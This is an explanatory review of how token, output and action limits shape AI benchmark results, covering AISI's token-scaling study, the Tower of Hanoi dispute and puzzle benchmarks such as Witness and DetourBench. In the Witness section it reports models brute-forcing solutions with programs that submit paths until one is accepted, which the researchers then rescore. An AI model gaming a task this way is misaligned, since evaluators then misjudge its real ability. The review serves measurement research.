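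On every benchmark in this analysis, newer models tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets than older ones, so they were often already ahead at 2.5 million tokens. That budget mostly hid how far ahead they were. The averages also don't show that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, it compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI also gives rough totals of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These totals rise faster than the formula allows, since a one-hour task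 should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. They are best read as loose illustrations.

Models can fail at long tasks because they are unreliable, not only because they run out of tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested models on mathematical programming puzzles. There, too, the number of tokens needed for a success rose more slowly than the time people needed. But the chance of success fell exponentially with human time, and the paper concludes that unreliability limited the models, rather than the effort each success took. In that case, a larger budget helps mainly by allowing more attempts.

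### Counting any correct answer

AISI counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. This rule raises the scores a lot. Between the first answer and the last useful one, the average success rate rose most on HLE, by about 17 points. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench each gained about 14 points, TerminalBench about 10 and FrontierMath about 6.

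Feedback mattered most on HLE. Further answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points without that feedback. A model that is told its last answer was wrong can rule it out and guess again. AISI had removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a question with only a few plausible answers still allows some guessing. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where further answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

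Guessing with feedback on whether an answer is right can't account for most of the gains from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the gain beyond the usual budget was 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it. On HLE, it was 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it, so roughly half of the 15.5-point gain depended on feedback.

Even without feedback, the rule favours the model, because a user who receives ten answers doesn't know which one is correct. It also prevents the curves from ever falling. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found that four open models, when allowed more tokens, failed some questions they had answered correctly with fewer. This happened on about 3 to 19 percent of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, even excluding answers that were cut off.

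McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the attempts without feedback, counting only the first answer or only the last one. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The paper states only in a footnote, without numbers, that its results on long attempts and on separate attempts were unchanged under all three rules.

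The footnote is hard to accept in full. On SWE-Bench Pro, later answers added 12.7 points without feedback, so counting only the first answer must lower the score, and the claim of no change can only be about the last answer. It is also unclear how the gain on HLE could remain if only first answers counted. Models had no tools and could reason for at most 16,000 tokens at a time, so most first answers should have come well before 64,000 tokens. The footnote may mean only that the general pattern across benchmarks stayed the same. The gain on FrontierMath, where models run code for a long time before answering, is less likely to depend on which answer counts.

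### Most attempts stopped early

HealthBench scores rose by only 0.3 points when the budget grew more than 600-fold, but hardly any attempt used the full budget. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer. Repeated answers also ended 92 to 98 percent of the attempts without feedback on FrontierMath, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, and 66 percent on TerminalBench. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows when models stop changing their answers under this prompt, and is little evidence of what they could do if they were made to use 10 million tokens.

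McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones, each started afresh, that shared the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench, where a score above 0.38 counted as a success, and from 42 to 61 percent on HLE. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. For three of the newer models, splitting the budget lowered the FrontierMath score.

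The HealthBench gain is probably overstated, because a fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. McFadyen and colleagues checked its grades against two stronger models and found that it scored about 17 percent of answers more than 0.2 points too high, on a scale that runs to 1, and about as many too low. They argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not when only the best of ten answers counts, because one generous grade is enough to raise the result. The chance of at least one such grade among ten answers would be 84 percent if the errors were independent, but it is lower because they cluster on certain questions. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which compares 21 models on 16 benchmarks, also warns that single runs understate what models can do, but that simply combining several runs overstates it because of noise.

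The HLE gain doesn't have this weakness, because the HLE grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. It also rejected 12 percent of the correct ones, so the scores are probably slightly too low.

### Newer agents with up to 100 million tokens

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by other researchers using newer models, supports part of AISI's result. The researchers gave four agent systems, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. These problems have no final correct answer, so a solution can always get better. When an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed its session, so the agents used most of their budget.

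All four systems kept improving as the budget grew. Liu and colleagues also asked whether one long session is better than restarting many times and keeping the best result. They compared solutions in pairs and converted the outcomes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the side with ten. Restarting therefore gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem.

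Several systems gained faster than this at first. After the first few compactions they gained no faster than restarts would have, and with the largest budgets all four gained more slowly on average. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions worked best, beating one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. A flat curve from one long attempt may therefore reflect poor use of the tokens. But Liu and colleagues did not compare successive versions of the same model, so their study doesn't test AISI's claim about generations.

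Compaction could also have distorted that claim. If older models lose more than newer ones when a summary replaces their earlier work, they will gain less from long attempts. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied the point at which compaction starts between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. This made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the newest models in AISI's main experiment. But it did affect GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research. The model scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later, though this result rests on two runs for each of three papers. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing software, GPT-5.3-Codex's score hardly changed.

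AISI's compaction started even earlier, at 130,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues didn't test Opus 4 or GPT-5, so early compaction may have hurt the performance of these older models in AISI's study. Newer models lose less performance when their context is summarized, which would then explain part of the gap between generations. This is a real advantage in long tasks, but the gap might have been smaller if compaction had started later.

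### Whether anyone would spend this much

Large token budgets are easiest to justify for hacking. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. An attacker can also usually tell whether a break-in has worked without an evaluator's help.

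Irregular suggests judging a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $100. The cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants results at a reasonable price. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model can carry out an attack at all should test larger budgets, because a well-funded attacker might use them.

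Software repair is similar, since programmers can run tests and let the model try again, although their tests may miss faults that the benchmark's hidden tests catch. The case is weaker for the other benchmarks. Someone asking a question like those in HLE has no answer key, so their results would be closest to the scores that count only the last answer and involve no feedback. A patient asking for medical advice will normally read one reply, and the usual 16,000 tokens are more than enough for that.

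Readers often can't tell which of these situations a published score describes. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of results on these benchmarks, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit.

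## Tower of Hanoi: answers longer than the output limit

A token limit matters most directly when the answer alone exceeds it. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once puzzles passed a certain size. Critics replied that the models had run out of room to write the solutions. That is true of the largest puzzles, but the models were already failing on much smaller ones. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the dispute.

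### Puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tasks that they could make harder in small steps. They chose four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward.
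- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

Most of the tests compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning, and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move. The solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

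Non-reasoning models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2 percent of its attempts at 8 disks and collapsed at 9. The collapse came much earlier in Checker Jumping, at 24 moves, and in River Crossing, at 11. Near the point of collapse, the models started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

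### How many disks fit in an answer

A player must move all the smaller disks out of the way before moving the largest, then put them back on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2^N − 1 moves. That is 255 moves for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15.

The prompt asked for every move in the form [1, 0, 2], which means that disk 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 2. This takes about 10 tokens if each number, comma and space counts separately, and perhaps half as many if the model's vocabulary combines some of them. The prompt also told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that obeyed would write the list at least twice. At 10 tokens per move, the totals are:

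| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, list written twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the smallest puzzle that doesn't fit has 13 disks if the model writes the list of moves once and 12 if it writes the list twice. If each move takes only 5 tokens and the model writes the list once, the smallest has 14 disks. From that size up, the highest possible score is zero, even for a model that can solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their paper.

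The output limit can't explain the failures at 8 disks, where even two full lists of moves would use only 8 percent of the tokens. The position of the errors also points to another cause. If a model runs out of space, its list should be correct up to the point where it breaks off, but these models made illegal moves early on. The paper reports that the first illegal move typically came within about 100 moves with 10 disks, and after 40 or 50 with 8 disks.

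### The comment and its token formula

The best-known reply was Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They argued that the collapse came where the models ran out of tokens, and estimated the length of an answer as

T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)² + C,

where C stands for the remaining text. The square comes from assuming that the model writes out the whole sequence again at every step. But the prompt asked for a complete list for each solution the model tried, not for each move. The formula also contradicts Apple's results, because it gives about 325,000 tokens for 8 disks, and DeepSeek-R1 solved some of those puzzles with at most 64,000.

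Opus and Lawsen also make an arithmetic error. They conclude that 7 or 8 disks would fit into 64,000 tokens, which would match the observed collapse, but by their own formula 7 disks need 80,645 tokens, so the limit would be 6. They later revised the comment to use a linear formula, 10(2^N − 1) + C, which allows 12 disks at 64,000 tokens, and conceded that most of the collapses occur well below 12 disks.

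The Decoder reports that Lawsen called the comment a joke filled with errors and was surprised when it went viral. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes an account in which Lawsen describes it as "obvious satire". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took this as further support for Apple's conclusions. But the comment's other objections don't depend on what Lawsen intended, and one of them turned out to be correct.

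### River crossings without a solution

Opus and Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles are impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can take at most five pairs across. Apple used a boat for three in every puzzle with four or more pairs, so every model was certain to score zero on puzzles with six or more.

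Shojaee and colleagues also removed these puzzles. They explain that six or more pairs need a boat that holds four, which would change the nature of the puzzle. They don't explicitly say that the original versions had no solution.

Removing the impossible puzzles barely improves the models' results, because they mostly failed from three pairs on. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, which take a few hundred tokens at most. Apple's paper includes a transcript in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails with two pairs. The model flags legal positions as violations, misses a real violation in its third move, and then marks its answer correct. The prompt's example of the answer format happened to be a valid solution for two pairs, so the model could have copied it. A single transcript doesn't show how often this happened, but neither the token limit nor an impossible puzzle can explain this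 failure.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable puzzles only, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with puzzles that used a boat for two, including the 11-move puzzle that Apple's models had failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

They conclude that Apple's River Crossing failures came from the unsolvable puzzles. This goes too far, since the models Apple tested also failed on solvable ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably better at this puzzle than those models.

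Their results do support another of the comment's objections, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but hardly any thought. Four or five pairs with a boat for three need far fewer crossings, but very few sequences work, so the player has to search for one.

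### A program instead of a list

Asking for the same answer in a shorter form can test whether answer length limits a model's performance. Opus and Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" with fewer than 5,000 tokens. They don't give scores or the number of attempts, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they made too few attempts for a reliable result.

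The result is easy to believe, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. But the new format changes the task. The same few lines solve the puzzle for 3 disks or for 15, so success at 15 doesn't measure how a model copes with larger puzzles. The computer also makes all the moves, so the test shows that the models know the method, but not whether they could carry it out themselves if the output limit allowed it.

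Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested this more directly by giving the models pseudocode for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Together, the two tests suggest that the models knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Apple found the same with Checker Jumping, but the pseudocode for that puzzle describes a trial-and-error search. Following it by hand is a lot of work, so that result is weaker evidence that the models can't follow instructions.

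The two sides also disagree about whether carrying out the steps by hand matters. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand the method. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, replies in a post quoted by The Decoder that ordinary chatbots come with a tool for running code, and asks why anyone should judge the model without it. Allowing the tool gives a better measure of what a chatbot can do for its users, but Apple's test is better for finding out how long a model can work without making a mistake, which also matters in tasks that no short program can solve.

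Chan also has a different explanation for why the models reasoned less on the largest puzzles. He thinks they recognised that writing out thousands of moves was hopeless and looked for a shortcut. There is some evidence for this in a replication cited by Opus and Lawsen, where a model broke off its list with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such an answer scores zero because of the required format, even if the model has tokens left. But giving up doesn't explain an illegal move at step 40, so Chan's explanation fits the largest puzzles better than the ones with 8 disks.

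### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues still had the model make the moves, but shortened each answer by splitting Tower of Hanoi into stages. In each request, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the current position and made a fixed number of moves. Every answer was far below the output limit, but the model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with only 4 disks. They mostly followed the rules but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

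*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 by having them move the disks one at a time through a tool. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each step, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks, and one mistake no longer ended the attempt. The models still failed on smaller puzzles than they did when they wrote the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated the same moves from there.

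These were the non-reasoning models, so the tool experiment doesn't directly test Apple's claim about reasoning models. Su and colleagues also ran each test only once. Their comparison runs, in which the models wrote the whole solution at once, did include reasoning models. The token limit in those runs was 30,000, less than half of Apple's, but no answer reached it and the models still collapsed by 8 disks. This is good evidence that the output limit didn't cause the collapse, even though Su and colleagues repeat the comment's original formula, which implies that an 8-disk solution wouldn't have fit within the limit.

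### Small errors over many moves

A collapse this sudden looks as if the models stop understanding the puzzle at a certain size. But a small and constant error rate can produce the same curve. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes N disks without an error with probability

p^(2^N − 1).

DeepSeek-R1's 18.2 percent at 8 disks corresponds to p of about 99.3 percent. With the same p, it would solve 9 disks, which need 511 moves, only about 3 percent of the time. That averages less than one success in 25 attempts, so the model could appear to collapse between 8 and 9 disks without getting any worse at single moves. Solving the puzzle in stages doesn't help much with this problem, because the model still has to get every move right.

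*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by varying the length of the answer while keeping the puzzle at 10 disks. The models had to give only the first c moves, and the disks' labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as c grew. The curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate, which the paper presents as evidence that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning.

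Shojaee and colleagues at Apple considered a related explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, which could eventually lead to a wrong move in a long answer. When the researchers turned the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, it collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9, which rules out random sampling as the main cause. The test doesn't rule out small errors in general, because a model can still make mistakes when it always picks its most likely token.

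Two findings fit a constant error rate less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, although its error rate per move should have been the same. The models that used a tool could recover from a bad move, but they kept returning to the same positions instead. Accumulated errors probably explain much of the collapse in long written answers, but these models also had trouble making progress from an unfamiliar position.

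*LEAD* (2026) uses a setup that could help separate these problems. It gives models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and asks for the position after every move, so an evaluator can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces. In one version the model works through many steps in the same context, and in another it sees only the current position and makes a single move.

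It is unclear how the leading models of 2026 would do on Apple's exact puzzles. In the nearest result, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on a different set of block-stacking tasks. Gemini 3.0 Pro works out which blocks are in the way and moves them one after another, and its reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the plan. The models Apple tested began to reason less as the puzzles became too hard for them, but these tasks may not have been hard enough to produce the same effect in Gemini 3.0 Pro.

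## Puzzle and search tasks with a limited number of actions

In Tower of Hanoi, the player has all the information from the start. In many other puzzles, the player first has to find something out, such as a secret rule or the one record that answers a question, and every probe uses up an action. With too few actions, even a perfect player sometimes fails, so the score ceiling is below 100 percent.

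### How much a fixed number of probes can find

Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of N places. An agent may check n of them, each check reveals only whether the target is there, and the agent must return a place it has checked. Every check before it finds the target gives the same result, so the results can't guide the search. Apart from the agent's own random choices, the list of places it will check is therefore fixed in advance. That list has at most n places, so the agent succeeds with probability at most n/N. *Raven* (2026), a paper on combining several agents, proves this bound and adds that it also holds for a team of agents that share the n checks. If the agent may name an unchecked place at the end, the bound rises to (n + 1)/N.

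An agent can learn more by asking about groups of places, such as "is it in the left half?". But n yes/no answers can form only 2^n different sequences, and the agent's final choice depends on the sequence it receives. It can therefore name at most 2^n different places, so it succeeds at most 2^n/N of the time.

Four yes-or-no answers can form 16 sequences, so no strategy can find the right one of 64 places more than 16/64, or 25 percent, of the time. An agent reaches this limit by halving the 64 places four times and guessing among the remaining four. If it could only check single places, four checks would succeed 6 percent of the time.

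A test like this still separates good questioners from poor ones. A model that wastes two of its four questions is left with 16 places and scores 6 percent. But two models that halve the remaining places with every question will tie at 25 percent, even if only one could keep track of a much longer search.

Prior knowledge raises both bounds, because the agent can start with the likeliest places. Suppose four of the 64 places have a 20 percent chance each and the other 60 share the remaining 20 percent. Four checks succeed 80 percent of the time, and four yes/no answers, which can distinguish among the 16 likeliest places, succeed 84 percent of the time. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) shows that when the number of questions is unlimited, the best strategy needs fewer than H + 1 on average, where H is the entropy, the probability-weighted average of log₂(1/p) over the places. Here H is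 3.5, so the agent needs fewer than 4.5 questions on average, compared with six when all places are equally likely.

The bounds also loosen when a reply can be more than yes or no. If each reply can take k values, n replies can distinguish k^n possibilities. Most puzzle benchmarks give such replies, so these formulas rarely yield a benchmark's exact ceiling.

### A game with exactly enough questions

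*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) allows only the minimum number of questions that can guarantee a win. One copy of a model sees N Wikipedia paragraphs and must identify which one a second copy has been given. It may ask exactly log₂ N yes/no questions, so ten for 1,024 paragraphs. The pair can win every game, but only if each question splits the remaining paragraphs in half and each answer is correct.

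Six models played 68 games each. Kimi K3 won 56, and Claude Opus 5 won only 28. The other five models together won 95 percent of the games with four paragraphs and 55 percent of those with 1,024 paragraphs. Potash attributes this decline to a constant risk of failure in each round, which adds up over a long game much as small errors do in Tower of Hanoi.

Opus 5's opening question got a "yes" only 22 percent of the time. A question with those odds yields 0.76 bits of information, compared with one bit for a question that splits the paragraphs evenly. At that rate, ten questions narrow 1,024 paragraphs down to about five instead of one. Some of the "no" answers were wrong, though. Potash had three other models judge the answers, and of the 34 that all three judged wrong, 32 were a "no" about something the paragraph's first sentence stated.

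When a model has only as many questions as it needs, it can't double-check a doubtful answer, and a fault in the harness does as much damage as a fault in the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash first lost all eight games with 1,024 paragraphs because the harness treated fragments of cut-off reasoning as questions and guesses. After Potash fixed this and lowered the reasoning effort, the model won six of the eight.

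### Witness: five levels or twenty

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 17 private puzzle games, with five runs per game. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid and submits it, without being told which paths are valid. After a rejected submission, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule.

A game has 20 levels. The first five introduce the rules on small grids, and the rest use larger grids. The player gets 300 actions per level, and a run ends at the first level the player fails to solve. Solving any level takes at least five actions, so 300 actions allow at most 60 attempts at a full solution.

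The score is RHAE, the comparison with human action counts that ARC-AGI-3 uses. Ning and colleagues compute it over the first five levels, which is their headline figure, and over all 20. They also report it without its two caps, one on the score for a level and one on the score for a game. The table shows the seven models that lead on the headline score:

| Model | First 5 levels | All 20 levels | First 5, no caps | All 20, no caps | Runs that solved all 20 (of 85) |
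|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 156.3 | 34.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 210.9 | 38.6 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | 12.8 | 224.1 | 59.5 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 182.7 | 50.0 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 3.1 | 119.2 | 15.2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 3.4 | 92.7 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 1.8 | 106.2 | 7.8 | 0 |

Fable 5 ranks first on the first five levels but fourth on all 20, where Astra Pro ranks first. Both gaps between the two models are large compared with the variation between runs. The weights explain much of the reversal. Later levels count for more, so the first five make up only 7 percent (15/210) of the 20-level score. Each fully solved run can also add more than a point to the average, and Astra Pro had ten such runs while Fable 5 had two. Fable 5 still solved slightly more levels in total, 414 against 399. It got through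 the opening levels of more games, while Astra Pro went further in the games it had worked out.

Removing the caps also drops Fable 5 from first to fourth over the first five levels and moves Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Uncapped scores heavily reward solving levels in few actions. A model that solves a level in 10 actions where people needed 30 scores 900 percent on it, so a few such results can dominate the average. Uncapped scores are useful for seeing how much more efficient a model is than people, but they are a poor measure of how many puzzles it can solve.

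Lifting the caps changes only how the scores are calculated, since every model still had 300 actions per level. That limit greatly affects what the scores mean, because a run ends when the model fails a level. Ning and colleagues report that Fable 5 solved 24 percent of the 1,700 levels. It failed 83 levels and never reached about 1,200, so it solved 83 percent of the levels it played. The levels it didn't reach are harder, so it would surely have solved a smaller share of them, but the 24 percent doesn't measure how it would have done on them.

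Ning and colleagues also told the models the rules of eight public games in advance, which gives some evidence on whether 300 actions are too few. Over the first five levels, Opus 5 scored 97.8 with the rules and 63.6 with general advice of the same length, and it solved all five levels in every run. The limit therefore leaves plenty of actions to carry out a solution on these small grids. It may still be too low for discovering the rules, and only a run with a higher limit could settle that.

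The rules hardly helped Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, which scored 9.1 with general advice and 10.1 with the rules. A version that the researchers trained on similar games rose from 20.2 to 47.7. Its score with the rules is probably too low, because 57 percent of its calls ran out of output tokens before producing a plan, and each time the harness played a random move that counted as one of the 300 actions.

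### Pixels, text and code

Ning and colleagues also ran four of the models under other harnesses. These are the scores over the first five levels of the private games:

| Harness | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, board as text | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Same, board as raw pixels | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Minimal, pixels and no memory support | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
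| Prime-Agent, which can run code | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |

Opus 5 reads the raw pixels about as well as the text, whereas Kimi K3 loses most of its score. The gap between them grows from 6 points to 22, although the puzzles and action limit stay the same. Under the minimal harness, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B both score zero, so those results alone don't show that one of them is much better at these puzzles.

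Prime-Agent nearly doubles Kimi K3's score and more than doubles the other three, partly through brute force. Models wrote programs that submitted one path after another until the game accepted one, an exhaustive search that needs no insight once there are enough tries. Ning and colleagues rescored the runs, excluding any level that a program had solved this way or without the model's involvement, along with all later levels of the same game. Opus 4.8's score fell from 59.9 to 37.2 and Opus 5's from 68.1 to 55.3.

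A stricter count included only levels whose winning moves the model had worked out without a program, and no model scored above 9.2. This shows that the Prime-Agent scores mostly measure skill at writing solvers. The stricter count doesn't estimate how the models would do without code, because a single level solved by a program excludes every level after it.

### DetourBench: one and a half times the shortest route

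Witness gives every level the same 300 actions, while *DetourBench* (2026) adjusts the limit to each task. Its agents open records, such as medical files, customs rulings or software advisories, until they have enough information to make a decision. Each access counts as one action. Opening a record can reveal the addresses of others, which the agent can then open directly.

Each task is small enough for a computer to search completely. The search starts with the records available at the outset, lists every situation the agent could reach with one access, then with two, and so on until it finds a success. This gives the length of the shortest possible route, L. The access budget is

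B = 1.5 × L, rounded up,

so a task with a shortest route of 12 accesses has a budget of 18. The same search, started from the point where a failed run stopped, shows how many more accesses it would have needed. The method is cheap for these tasks, taking at most 0.3 seconds, but the number of situations can grow very quickly in larger ones.

Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each. Of the 375 runs, 276 succeeded and 99 failed, including 95 that failed because the agent ran out of accesses. These 95 runs ended a median of three accesses short of the goal, and 47 of them ended within two accesses of it. Only 7.6 percent of the accesses in failed runs were repeats or errors, so the agents mostly used their accesses on records they hadn't seen before.

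It is hard to say whether these agents were inefficient or the budget was too small. The search that finds the shortest route has access to the contents of every record from the start, but an agent without that access may have to open the wrong records first when several look alike. *DetourBench* acknowledges this advantage but doesn't correct for it.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 18 accesses for a task whose shortest route takes 12. At each of four points along the route, it faces four records that look the same, only one of which is useful. It opens zero, one, two or three wrong records before the useful one, all equally likely. The agent has six spare accesses but needs more than six in 106 of the 256 possible combinations, so it fails 41 percent of the time without making an avoidable mistake. With a budget of 24, twice the shortest route, it would never fail.

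There is also good evidence that some of the real failures were avoidable. Under the same budgets, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 96 percent of its runs, with all three failures on one task, and Kimi K3 succeeded in 92 percent. An agent without the map can therefore finish nearly every task within its budget. The other three models presumably made worse choices among the records or knew less about the subject.

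Those three, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM-5.2, scored 61, 60 and 59 percent, and here the action limit could be hiding a difference. GLM's unfinished runs had covered 83 percent of the distance to the goal on average, and DeepSeek's 71 percent, so GLM might gain more from a higher limit. But this comparison is weak because the two models failed on partly different tasks.

Two extra accesses could have rescued at most the 47 runs that were within two accesses of finishing, which would raise the overall success rate from 74 percent to no more than 86 percent. We don't know how many of them would have finished, because *DetourBench* always set the limit at 1.5 times the shortest route. Its failures show that the agents needed more accesses than that limit allowed, but not whether they could have done the tasks at all.

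### Benchmarks that tried several limits

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), which measures whether agents learn from experience, comes closest to the missing test. It varied the step limit from the length of the shortest path to six steps more. With no extra steps, agents without experience never succeeded, while agents that could use earlier attempts succeeded 7 or 15 percent of the time, depending on which of two learning methods they used. Each increase in the limit raised the success rates of all three groups without changing their order. The experienced agents improved faster, so the strictest limit understated how much they had learned.

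In other studies, the effect of a higher limit ranges from almost none to a change in how the systems rank. In *EpiBench* (2026), where agents gather evidence from research papers, success rose when the limit went from 5 tool calls to 10, but hardly at all from 10 to 15. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) raised the limit on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 15 steps to 30. This helped GPT-OSS-20B a little, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B stayed well ahead of it. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents manipulate 3D scenes, raising the limit from 10 steps to 150 increased scores by 12 to 28 points and changed the ranking of the systems.

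*SceneActBench* got its curve by scoring intermediate stages of long runs, much as AISI did with tokens. That shows how far an agent had got by step 10, but an agent forced to stop there may act differently. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), a study of agent memory, reran a set of questions with a limit of six steps instead of two. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose by less than 2 points, but its wrong answers within the evaluation budget fell from 38 to 10 percent, and runs that went over that budget rose from none to 38 percent. The two-step limit had apparently led the model to answer too early.

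### When a limit measures a skill

An action limit measures a skill if a better player could have avoided wasting actions. In *RevengeBench* (2026), models try to reconstruct a hidden game-playing program by running experiments, called probes, with five allowed per round. Weaker models more often submit probes that don't run, which use up the budget and reveal nothing. Some do worse with probes than without them. Extra probes might raise their scores, but the low scores fairly reflect how well they experiment.

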